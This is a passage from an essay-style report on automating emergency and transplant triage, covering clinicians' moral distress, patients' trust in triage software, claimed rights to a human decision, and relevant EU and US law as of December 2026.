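Whether this would help clinicians depends partly on the kind of distress they feel. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in 1984 for what nurses feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but their institution prevents them from doing it. A doctor who can't tell whether Elsa or Farid should have the ventilator faces no such institutional barrier. Later writers often use the term for both kinds of distress.

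Many surveys measured distress among intensive care staff during the pandemic, but it is hard to tell from them how much distress came from having to choose between patients. Staff were also coping with large numbers of deaths, long shifts, the risk of infection and bans on family visits. Few US hospitals rationed ventilators under their protocols, so there was little chance to test whether triage officers protected bedside staff. Danaher's claim that delegating these choices to machines would reduce the burden is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how people cope and on examples such as the moderators, with no measurements from hospitals that tried it.

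Taking the choice away from clinicians could also create moral distress of the kind Jameton described, because they would still have to carry out decisions they might reject. A nurse who has cared for Grace for a week and believes the ranking is wrong may have to watch the ventilator go to Elsa. A committee can at least hear the nurse's objection and reply to it. A hospital that used software would need to give somebody that job.

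## Does patients' trust give a reason to keep a human deciding?

Patients may distrust triage software even when the hospital has appointed someone to answer for it. Trust between patients and clinicians may be valuable in itself, and if nobody can really trust software, automating triage would lose that value even if patients behaved as before. Distrust may also change results, because wary patients may leave out facts, ignore the software's advice or stay at home.

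### Relying on a machine and trusting a doctor

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) begins by distinguishing relying on people from trusting them. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at 9am and return at 7pm every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do so again next Monday. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, makes an appointment with Dr Smith, his GP of 15 years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

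Philosophers disagree about what Brendan has that Stan lacks. For Russell Hardin, it is the belief that Dr Smith takes Brendan's interests into account because they are Brendan's. Hardin would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, Brendan is counting on Dr Smith's goodwill. Others think trust involves an obligation, so Brendan both expects Dr Smith to help and thinks she ought to. Hatherley argues that AI cannot be trusted in any of these senses, because it has no motives and it makes no sense to blame it for letting a patient down.

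This would hardly matter if AI were only a tool, like a stethoscope, because Brendan would still be trusting Dr Smith's judgement about what it showed. But if the software becomes more accurate than Dr Smith, she ought to defer to it, much as Bishop and Trout recommend. Brendan then depends on the software for the judgement itself, and Dr Smith mostly passes it on. Hatherley concludes that relationships between patients and doctors could become shallower. On this view, that would be a real loss, because sick people are vulnerable and have to entrust themselves to someone else. That dependence makes the relationship valuable and gives the doctor a duty not to abuse it.

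Some philosophers reply that trust doesn't have to be modelled on relationships between people. On their account, to trust something is to rely on it with little monitoring or control, so a doctor who no longer double-checks a model's predictions trusts the model. But Stan would also trust Jane in this sense once he stopped watching her house, and Brendan would still have something that Stan lacks. People can therefore trust AI in one legitimate sense, but patients may lose something when that is the only kind of trust available.

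Mainz, in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to Hatherley: AI can be trustworthy on at least one account of trust between agents, we mostly care whether AI is reliable, and trust doesn't by itself create obligations. The objection about obligations seems right, at least in an emergency department. An unconscious patient trusts nobody, and a man who distrusts doctors may arrive only because his wife insisted, yet the staff owe both the same care as anyone else because their duty comes from their job. Hatherley could accept this and still say that a nurse, unlike software, has a duty to the patient.

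The objection about reliability is more serious. If software would catch a dangerous complication that Dr Smith would miss, few people would advise Brendan to stick with her judgement for the sake of the relationship. This suggests reliability usually matters more than trust, but trust could still be decisive when the software is only slightly better.

### Three minutes with a triage nurse

Brendan has known Dr Smith for 15 years, but a triage nurse may have only three minutes with a patient, who may never learn the nurse's name.

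Hardin's condition is difficult for a nurse to meet in those three minutes, and perhaps the nurse shouldn't meet it. The nurse has to weigh each patient's needs against those of everyone else in the waiting room, so no patient can expect the nurse to take their side. A nurse can more easily show goodwill, for example by noticing that someone is frightened and checking on them ten minutes later. We place roughly this kind of trust in a stranger when we ask them to watch a suitcase. The nurse also has a full professional obligation from the first minute, but so does the hospital, and the hospital's obligation remains if software assigns the levels.

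Most patients at a triage desk probably trust the hospital more than the particular nurse, since they would have accepted whoever was on shift. Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions out of the argument. Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, interviewed 12 patients and 14 professionals who had used an AI triage application in Swedish primary care. Many, particularly patients, saw no need to question its output because a health system they trusted was using it.

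If software made the triage decision, a nurse could also still take the patient's pulse, explain the wait and keep an eye on the room. Some evidence suggests that software can take over part of an encounter without making it colder. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist. The analysis included 2,069 patients at two centres in China. Consultations were shorter with PreA, at 3.14 minutes against 4.41, but patients who used it without help from staff rated ease of communication higher, at 3.99 out of 5 against 3.44 without it, and found the doctor more attentive. The specialists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't test Hatherley's worry about doctors losing authority.

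A nurse's goodwill helps patients less if the nurse can't act on it, such as when a patient is getting worse and the nurse can only reply that the computer chose level 4. Hatherley's argument therefore gives some support for letting nurses move patients up the queue, but much less for having them make every decision. The argument is stronger for people waiting for a transplant, who may see the same doctor every month for two years.

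### What patients tell triage software

The Swedish interviews also provide some direct evidence on whether patients behave differently with triage software. Patients described their symptoms in an automated chat, which asked follow-up questions and then sent a clinician a report on the symptoms, their urgency and possible diagnoses. The clinician was still responsible for the patient's care.

Some patients exaggerated their problems, fearing that with so many questions they would never reach a clinician. One, worried about being sent to a website with sleep advice, thought it was easy to feel "you have to exaggerate your problems". Clinicians had noticed the exaggeration too. Patients also worried about who would store their answers and whether the information could affect them later, which made some less comfortable giving it.

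Exaggeration harms patients who answer honestly. If two people have the same pain, and one rates it 5 out of 10 and the other 8, software that relies on their ratings will put the honest one further back in the queue, whereas a nurse who can see them both might not. But people exaggerate to nurses and receptionists as well, and Steerling and colleagues had no comparison group. These patients also seem to have been reacting less to the AI than to the fear that nobody would see them. A shorter questionnaire, or a promise that a clinician would reply to everyone, might have been enough to get honest answers.

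Trust can also lead to lost information. One patient pointed out that confident patients won't repeat what they have already typed, because they assume the doctor has read it. If the doctor hasn't, neither the doctor nor the patient will notice what is missing.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers also recruited patients through the application after their cases had closed, so they would have missed anyone who gave up on the chat and went elsewhere.

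### Attitudes to automated triage

Patients seem to favour AI much less for triage than for other medical tasks. *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 198 patients with scan appointments at a German hospital in 2022 and 2023. Of those who answered the relevant question, 87.2% favoured using AI in diagnosis and 73.1% in treatment, but only 28.2% favoured it in triage. Even among patients who supported AI in medicine generally, 72.6% did not support it for triage.

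The researchers describe this as rejection, which may be too strong. Patients ticked the areas where they favoured AI, so someone with no opinion about triage would have left that box empty. The researchers suggest that triage makes people anxious and that many don't understand how it works even when humans do it. They cite a survey in which about a third of respondents didn't know why some people who arrived later saw a doctor sooner.

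Larger surveys cover AI in medicine more generally. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports that 64% of respondents thought healthcare should use AI and 12% opposed it. But 50% thought you couldn't trust a computer to make a medical decision, while 23% thought you could. Many people who welcome AI in hospitals therefore don't want it to have the final say.

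Experiments can show how much trust depends on the word "AI" alone. *Who is more trustworthy?* (Chen, Wang and Qiu, 2026) reports four online experiments with 976 people in total. In the first, 191 people looked at screenshots of the same triage consultation about a persistent headache. Some saw a human doctor's name and photograph, and others saw a robot-like avatar. They then rated their trust in the doctor on a seven-point scale. The fourth experiment repeated this with 220 people, whom the researchers grouped by how favourable they already were to AI.

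| Who gave the ratings | Trust in AI | Trust in human doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the first experiment | 5.04 | 6.09 |
| More favourable to AI (fourth experiment) | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Less favourable to AI (fourth experiment) | 3.30 | 4.76 |

Every group trusted the human doctor more than the AI, even though the advice was identical. The gap was about a third as large among people already favourable to AI, and these people trusted the AI more than the less favourable group trusted the human doctor. Some people may be more trusting of any source of medical advice.

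None of the participants in these experiments knew how well either doctor performed. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), Rolison, Gooding and colleagues gave UK residents that information in a series of studies. They asked whether human staff or an autonomous computer program should rank patients waiting for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy. In one study, 153 people read an independent panel's ratings of how the program compared with staff on avoiding errors, avoiding bias, and flexible thinking and communication. They answered on a scale from −3 (humans most appropriate) to 3 (the program most appropriate).

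When the human and the program performed equally, people slightly preferred the human, with an average answer of −0.24. The average rose to 0.33 when the program was better at avoiding errors and otherwise equal, and to 0.89 when it was much better. People also preferred the program when it was better at avoiding bias, or at thinking and communicating. In an earlier study in the series, people gave the least weight to whether the decision-maker was compassionate. Patients who want compassion from staff may not need it from whoever decides the order of a waiting list.

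Rolison and colleagues, however, cite experiments by Longoni and colleagues in which people preferred a physician's assessment even when told that a computer's was as good or better, partly because they thought a computer would overlook what was unique about them. Patients may also feel less anxious on a waiting list for physiotherapy than in a waiting room full of sick people.

People's acceptance of a decision can depend heavily on who benefits from it. Lünich and Kieslich (2021), in *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, surveyed 1,602 Germans when vaccines were still scarce. They told each person that either a computer system or the country's vaccination commission had decided to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners early. Putting prisoners first lowered the decision's perceived legitimacy by about 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Greater trust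 in the decision-maker did not reduce this drop, whether the decision came from the computer or the commission. So a hospital shouldn't count on patients' trust in a human committee to make unpopular priorities acceptable. The researchers don't report whether people considered the commission's decisions more legitimate overall than the computer's.

### Would distrust keep patients away?

How much people say they trust the source of a medical recommendation is a poor guide even to whether they say they would follow it. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 US adults in 2024 for *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*. Each person read six medical scenarios in which a recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator, or a doctor using AI. They then rated how likely they were to follow the recommendation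 and how much they trusted its source.

The odds of trusting a doctor alone were 1.35 times the odds of trusting a doctor who used a calculator, while the odds for a doctor with AI were 0.59 times as high as for the doctor with a calculator. The odds of trusting a doctor alone were therefore about 2.3 times those of trusting a doctor with AI. For following the recommendation, the corresponding figures were 0.88 and 0.84, a ratio of only about 1.05. Using AI seems to have greatly reduced trust in the doctor while hardly changing what people intended to do.

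What the doctor recommended mattered much more. In one scenario, an emergency doctor recommended sending home a patient with a low predicted risk from heart failure. The odds that people would accept this were about a quarter of the odds that they would agree to treatment for sepsis. People are apparently reluctant to be sent home, whoever recommends it. But every recommendation in the survey came from a doctor, so the results may not apply to software acting alone, and people may not do what they say they would.

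It is possible to work out how much avoidance would cancel the benefit of better triage. Suppose 100 critically ill people would come to a department with human triage, where nurses flag 66 of them, as in the Californian hospitals. Software would flag 80% of those who come, but $x$ of the 100 stay at home because they don't trust it. If staying at home is $h$ times as bad as being missed at the desk, the software does better when

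$$hx + 0.2(100 - x) < 34.$$

If the two are equally bad, the software does better unless 18 or more people stay away. But staying away is probably worse, because staff may still notice a patient deteriorating in the waiting room. If it is three times as bad, five people staying away are enough to cancel the benefit. The 80% figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many people would stay away from a real emergency department. A hospital that introduced the software at some sites before others could compare how many people came, how many left before seeing anyone, and how ill they were on arrival.

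Distrust may also fade with experience. In the multinational survey, 77.3% of patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI would improve healthcare, compared with 48.5% of patients overall. But people who like AI are more likely to learn about it, so teaching patients about AI may not have the same effect. Experience can also increase distrust, because seeing an algorithm make a mistake can cause algorithm aversion, according to research that Lünich and Kieslich cite. One widely reported death like Iris's might undo the trust built by years of good results.

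The answers may be out of date. Several of these studies came out in 2026, but Baldus and colleagues collected their answers in 2022 and 2023, and Rossi and colleagues collected theirs in 2024.

### Preferences that rest on a mistake

Some people may want a nurse to decide because they think nurses make fewer mistakes than software. If they are wrong, giving them a nurse makes them less likely to get the accurate decision they want. A preference like this seems a weak reason to keep the nurse.

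Most objections to automated triage may not be of this kind. Only 14.3% of the patients Baldus and colleagues asked thought AI made more diagnostic mistakes than doctors, while 27.3% thought doctors made more and the rest expected the same number. So most of the patients who didn't favour AI for triage can't have been objecting to its accuracy, unless they thought it was worse at triage than at diagnosis. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 interview-based and similar studies with 528 participants, and concluded that many patients' concerns rest on facts rather than misunderstandings. Patients worried about data leaks, biased algorithms and unclear responsibility, all of which are real problems.

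Mistaken beliefs still matter if they change what people do. A man with chest pain who stays at home because of a false rumour about the software is in as much danger as one who stays at home for a good reason. The hospital should try to correct the rumour, but it may have to keep a nurse making the triage decisions until people believe the correction.

Hospitals don't accommodate every preference that affects patients' behaviour. If some patients stayed away because of a nurse's race, most of us would think it wrong to replace the nurse, even if doing so brought them back. Distrust of software is easier to accommodate, because choosing not to use software doesn't wrong it. The harm falls on patients whose conditions the software would have caught and the nurse misses, and they may not share the distrust. Someone who knows that the software is more accurate and still wants a nurse isn't making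 a factual mistake, but that doesn't settle how much accuracy other patients should lose for that preference.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

A hospital could make patients trust its software by presenting it differently, without making it any better at recognising a heart attack. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave an AI the same photograph and introduction as the human doctor, while still labelling it as AI. People then felt about as close to it as to the human (5.59 and 5.69 on a seven-point scale), compared with 3.99 for the AI without the human-like introduction. In another experiment, the effect held for a sore throat but not for a suspected HIV infection, where people felt much closer to the human.

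Sounding caring is also different from caring. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that raters across several studies scored chatbots' replies about one standard deviation higher for empathy than physicians' replies. In the experiment in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, participants rated a chatbot's replies as more empathic and more trustworthy than physicians' replies. They also rated replies as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, and they gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician. Hospitals have good reason not to treat patients' trust as a goal in itself, because if trust were all that mattered, they should put doctors' names on chatbots' messages, which would deceive patients.

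People can also trust software too much because they expect it to be unbiased. Rolison and colleagues found that people thought programs were better than staff at making unbiased decisions, and they cite research showing that people are less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as biased when an algorithm produces it. Yet the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it didn't use race. Lünich and Kieslich describe a simpler failure in Bavaria, where software ranked people for vaccine appointments by age. It gave high-risk people under 80 a random age between 80 and 100, so almost all of them ranked above people who were actually 80.

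Clinicians don't always deserve trust either. Rolison and colleagues cite a systematic review by FitzGerald and Hurst, which found about as much unconscious bias among healthcare professionals as in the wider population and linked it to poorer care. In the survey by Rossi and colleagues, where every recommendation involved a doctor, people who reported more discrimination in medical settings trusted the recommendations less. It would be a mistake to treat this distrust as a misunderstanding that better communication could correct.

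Hatherley's argument may even count against human triage for these patients. A nurse who can feel goodwill towards a patient can also feel contempt, while software can feel neither. A woman whose pain staff have dismissed before might reasonably prefer that software set her place in the queue, because it has no attitude towards her. She would also have reason to worry that developers had trained it on the decisions of the staff who dismissed her. Before trusting either, she could ask the hospital how often the nurse and the software had each missed serious illness in patients like her.

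## Do patients have a right to a human decision?

Jamal comes to an emergency department with stomach pain. Triage software assigns him to level 4, and he waits three hours. The doctor finds nothing serious, so the software ranked him correctly and the wait did him no harm. As he leaves, he learns that no person decided how long he would wait, and he feels that the hospital has wronged him.

Jamal is claiming a right to a human decision. He can't complain that the software was inaccurate, or that a nurse would have seen him sooner. Rights protect people even when overriding them would do slightly more good overall, and the person who holds a right can usually insist on it or waive it. A hospital can also have duties that give patients no such power. For example, it has to test its fire alarms, and no patient can excuse it from doing so.

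Defenders of a right to a human decision usually argue that patients should be treated as individuals, that they are owed reasons, or that they should be free to refuse AI.

### Being reduced to a percentage

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people about invented cases in which a computer had, for instance, refused someone a loan, denied them a promotion or frozen their bank account. Some participants objected to statistical inference itself. One complained that the system was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage", and another that someone compared with other people "isn't the same person".

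Some were more comfortable when the computer judged people on their own records, such as existing debts. They also accepted a refusal more readily if the explanation showed what the applicant could do differently, such as borrow less. None of the cases was medical, and neither point helps much in triage. Triage doesn't rank patients by past conduct, and a patient who learns that a faster pulse would have put him in level 3 can't do much with that information, though he might exaggerate his symptoms next time.

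Clinicians also judge patients by comparing them with other people. Suppose 3% of adults with stomach pain need emergency surgery, but only 2% of those under 50 do, and only 0.5% of those under 50 with a normal pulse and temperature. Jamal belongs to all three groups. The last figure is the most useful, but it is still a fact about a group. If a nurse sees him standing comfortably and lowers her estimate again, she does so because other patients who stood comfortably turned out not to need surgery.

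In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) cites the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who holds that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On that view, the hospital may owe Jamal a closer look, but software that can read his records might provide it just as well as a nurse could.

Huq does find one use of statistics that seems objectionable, which is holding people liable on the odds alone. This objection doesn't carry over to triage, which predicts what will happen to patients and doesn't punish them for what they have done. Courts want a different kind of evidence before they hold someone liable. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend walking past believes it because she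 sees it. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Courts want evidence like the friend's, partly because punishing people on the odds alone would not deter them. They would have no reason to behave if the odds were against them whatever they did.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a more promising version of the argument. It holds that before imposing a harm on someone, a decision-maker must take due care to find out whether the rule fits that person, and must be more confident when more is at stake. Suppose Jamal was taking steroids after a kidney transplant. Steroids can mask the signs of a serious infection, but the software didn't take them into account. Even if he turned out to be fine and the ranking was correct, he would have a legitimate complaint, because the hospital had no good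 reason to be confident that its rule fitted him.

This right applies to people who use algorithms as well as to the algorithms. A nurse who follows the flowchart without asking about steroids violates it, while software could respect it by asking everyone about them or by referring unusual patients to a nurse. Spending two extra minutes on due care for each of 30 patients also takes an hour of a nurse's time, and the last person in the queue may be critically ill. So Jamal can reasonably ask for a check proportionate to his risk, but that doesn't entitle him to have a person do it.

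### Reasons that a losing patient can contest

Alex London defends opaque models by comparing them with poorly understood treatments such as aspirin. In *“Just” accuracy?* (2022), Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues think this defence is weaker when a treatment is scarce. A patient who takes aspirin gets its benefit, but a patient whom an algorithm passes over for a liver may die. They argue that procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made and not only its results, requires a process that someone can explain. Without an explanation, it is hard to tell whether an irrelevant fact affected the ranking, or who is responsible if it did.

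Liver allocation shows how decisions can become harder to explain as models improve. Many countries use an older score based on three blood results. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 facts, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor, but people can still work out how much each one counts. Neural networks can predict survival after a transplant more accurately, but no one can report how much each fact counts in their predictions.

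How much explanation a patient needs depends on what she wants to contest. Suppose Karin is fourth in line when three livers become available, and one of the blood results in her file is out of date. If the hospital shows her the file, she can spot the mistake and ask staff to run the model again, even if nobody understands how the model works. She needs a readable model only if she objects to how much the blood result counts. That rule affects everyone on the list, and the hospital shouldn't change it for her alone. Rueda and colleagues mention a standard for such rules, Norman Daniels's "accountability for reasonableness", which calls for public reasons and a way to revise decisions. A hospital could meet that standard, and show Karin her file, without having a person rank the patients.

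If patients have a right to reasons, nurses probably violate it every day, because they often can't explain a snap judgement. Huq makes a similar point about officials. The US Supreme Court, for instance, turns down appeals without explaining why. Huq adds that algorithms have reasons behind them, which their designers supplied when they chose the data and the outcome to predict. Those reasons would help explain why the hospital uses this rule, but not why Karin is fourth, which is what she wants to know.

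Rueda and colleagues accept that a hospital may sometimes use an opaque model, if it explains why it adopted the model, what was done to prevent bias and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. They worry less about opacity when everyone will eventually get the resource and only the order has to be decided. Emergency departments mostly fit that description, but a place in the queue can matter as much as a refusal, as it did for Iris, who died while waiting for her turn.

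Most people seem willing to give up some explanation for accuracy. Rueda and colleagues cite experiments by Nussberger and colleagues in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability but tended to choose accuracy when treatments were scarce and they had to choose between the two. In a study of citizens' juries, most jurors also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, though not for criminal justice. Because people who answer such questions don't know whether they will be the one who loses, their answers are a fairly good guide to what rule to adopt. But Karin still has a complaint if the hospital uses the wrong blood result and won't let her see it.

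An explanation may also fail to tell patients why an algorithm reached its result. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a radiologist whose software puts the chance that a nodule is cancerous at 87% and highlights part of the scan. When the patient asks why, the radiologist can't say. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty using health information, and more technical detail can lead patients to give up and defer to the doctor. In an online experiment by Binns and colleagues with 325 people, the style of explanation made little difference to how just a decision seemed. It mattered mainly in a smaller experiment, where people could compare several explanations of the same case. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are, most of which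 a triage nurse could pass on in a minute.

### Refusing the software

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed that patients be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning and have physicians do all of it. Their proposal would not let patients refuse every machine with AI in it. In a later paper, *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they describe the right to withdraw mainly as a political right. It lets citizens act on concerns about AI's role in society, as long as those concerns are rational and appeal to reasons that other citizens could accept.

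Iñigo de Miguel Beriain agrees that patients should have the right but rejects this basis for it, because someone would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational enough. Hospitals don't ask a Jehovah's Witness to justify refusing a blood transfusion. De Miguel Beriain would base the right on individual autonomy and respect for a plurality of views. On this account, distrust of the software is reason enough for a patient to ask for a human decision. But the right would not apply if honouring it meant giving harmful or futile treatment, cost too much, or deprived other patients of adequate care.

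That last limit matters most in triage. Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day, and a nurse spends one minute on each with software and five without it. If 5% refuse the software, the nurses need an extra 40 minutes a day, which seems manageable. If half refuse, they need nearly seven extra hours, and everyone waits longer. Few of the patients Baldus and colleagues surveyed favoured AI in triage, so many patients might refuse. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* likewise considers a refusal less compelling when it would require the hospital to maintain parallel staff or systems.

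Refusing the software could also move a patient up the queue. Nurses in the Californian hospitals often rated patients too urgently. If software made that mistake less often, Jamal might get a more urgent rating by asking for a nurse, and people who accepted the software would then wait longer. Patients would soon learn to refuse the software for this reason.

The right to a human decision is easier to honour when a hospital compares each patient with a standard rather than with other patients. A physician can decide whether to admit someone with a bleeding stomach without looking at the Glasgow-Blatchford score, although beds may still be scarce. The right hardly makes sense for a liver transplant, because Karin can't be on a ranked waiting list and also refuse to be compared with the other patients on it. Even if a committee placed her by hand, it would have to decide whether she came before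 or after patients with scores.

The comparison with refusing treatment is also weaker than it looks. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* says that under UK law patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but finds it less clear that they could refuse to let AI analyse slides of their tissue, because medical professionals usually decide how to process samples. The right to refuse treatment protects a patient's body, and triage software does nothing to Jamal's. He is free to leave, but that doesn't entitle him to have a nurse choose his place in the queue. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that a right to refuse means little unless there is a clinically reasonable alternative.

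Ploug and Holm themselves see drawbacks in refusing AI. Patients who refuse it lose its benefits, and they avoid its errors without correcting them. As the benefits grow, people may also consent out of habit. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which another, independent AI system could provide. At present, second opinions are practical only when treatment isn't urgent, because another doctor needs time to study the case, but a second triage system could give one in seconds.

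Someone would still have to decide what to do when the two systems disagree. Suppose each system catches 80% of critically ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and their errors are independent. Using the more urgent rating for each patient would catch 96% of the critically ill but wrongly flag 19% of the others. In practice, systems trained on similar records would share many errors, so the gain would be smaller. If the extra cases caught justify the extra false alarms, a hospital should probably give every patient a second opinion, including those too ill to ask for one.

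### Would a better machine decision serve patients more?

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Cases like hers are the most sympathetic argument for a human decision. Huq takes them seriously but replies that a policy should be judged by all the errors it produces, and that human review adds errors as well as removing them. For example, after a 2005 Supreme Court decision gave US federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, the differences between judges' sentences rose sharply.

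Huq thinks limiting review to people who lose and then appeal doesn't solve the problem. Those who appeal may be wealthier or better informed, and some will have no good case. Reversing a correct decision also harms people, such as the needy person who would otherwise have received the benefit.

Triage fits this description well, but the balance of benefit and harm may differ. Suppose software puts 100 patients in level 4, and five of them should have been ranked as more urgent. Twenty patients appeal to a nurse, including three of those five. The nurse moves up two of the three and six of the other 17. The appeals have corrected two errors and created six, so accuracy has fallen. But if a missed emergency is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, the appeals still did more good than harm. They did not help the two misclassified patients who never appealed, who may have been confused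 or unable to speak the nurse's language. Rechecking everyone who has waited an hour would help them too.

Some people want an appeal so that they can ask for an exception. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in four countries, using scenarios that included stroke diagnosis. Participants thought that AI follows rigid criteria and lacks what the researchers call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. At a triage desk, negotiating would often move patients who argue well ahead of others who aren't there to respond.

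Huq doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. People may prefer a machine because they don't feel judged by it, as some users of a therapy chatbot do, and so may patients whom staff have dismissed. Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The phrase covers more than statistical calibration, since the tool must also not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. Huq wants further work on what due process, privacy and equality demand.

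For Jamal, that would mean a right to software that his hospital had tested on patients like him and corrected where it failed. That right seems worth more to most patients than a nurse's signature. One patient would struggle to enforce it, because he could learn almost nothing from a single ranking about whether the system is sound. Jamal would need access to audits, or a regulator acting for him. Industry standards could also be low, as the wide use of Epic's sepsis model suggests.

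Huq writes about decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare, and excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he considers unsuitable for machines. Much of triage has such a component, as the choice between Elsa, Farid and Grace showed. So Huq's argument supports letting software make the forecast and apply a rule that people have chosen, but not letting it choose the rule. Solove and Matsumi (2024), who are warier of automation, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. But they observe that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

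### The law in December 2026

Several laws and a statement by the World Medical Association are now relevant to whether software may decide alone. The laws include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk.

| Rule | What it requires | Right or duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions that software makes alone | Right of the patient |
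| AI Act, human oversight | People who can override or stop a high-risk system | Duty of the developer and hospital |
| AI Act, explanation | An account of the system's part in a decision that seriously affects someone | Right of the patient |
| State laws in California, Arizona and Texas | Limits on automated denials of care as medically unnecessary | Duty of the insurer |
| World Medical Association statement | A physician's involvement in AI-assisted care | Professional norm without legal force |

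Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a right to a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Because triage software uses health data, it may make such decisions alone only if the patient explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. Article 22 is a general right over personal data. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024), neither the traditional list of patients' rights nor the AI Act contains a specific right against automated medical decisions. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* reports that a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights would add one,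 along with a right to meaningful human contact.

Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision, so having a clinician there to protect patients may weaken their legal claim. If software assigns triage levels on its own, a patient can invoke Article 22. But if a nurse approves each level with a click after two seconds, the hospital can reply that a human decided.

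The reply might not succeed. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A triage level that nurses almost always accept looks similar, but the case was about lending, and it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to hospitals.

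The AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. These rules don't require a nurse to make each decision, and Jamal can't use them to demand a human decision. A legal requirement for oversight also doesn't guarantee that it catches errors.

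These oversight duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including triage. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Some triage software is also a medical device, so a manufacturer might argue for the later date, but December 2027 is the safer assumption because the Act lists triage explicitly.

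The Act also gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so a nurse's approval doesn't remove it. It may therefore be more useful to patients like Jamal than Article 22. But as Ankolekar notes, neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

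The Oviedo Convention, an older European treaty on medicine and human rights, requires care to meet professional standards. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* asks whether a triage chatbot could count as a "person" performing a "medical act" under the convention. If it can't, replacing clinicians with chatbots might breach the convention. The report leaves this open. Germany and the United Kingdom have not joined the convention.

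In the United States, the clearest requirements for a human decision apply to insurers. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary. Software that assists must consider the patient's own clinical circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review such denials. Texas bars automated systems from making such adverse decisions, even in part.

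These laws restrict only denials, so software may still approve care. That works for insurance, where approving one patient's scan doesn't directly cancel another's. In triage, moving one patient up moves another back, so a hospital can't leave only the favorable decisions to software. The laws also don't cover hospitals deciding whom to treat first.

The World Medical Association, an international federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement on AI in October 2025. Under the statement, AI should support physicians' judgement without replacing it, and a physician should stay in the loop. The statement gives Jamal no enforceable right. It also applies awkwardly to the triage desk, where the software would usually replace a nurse.

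## Does keeping a clinician in charge work, and is it worth the cost?

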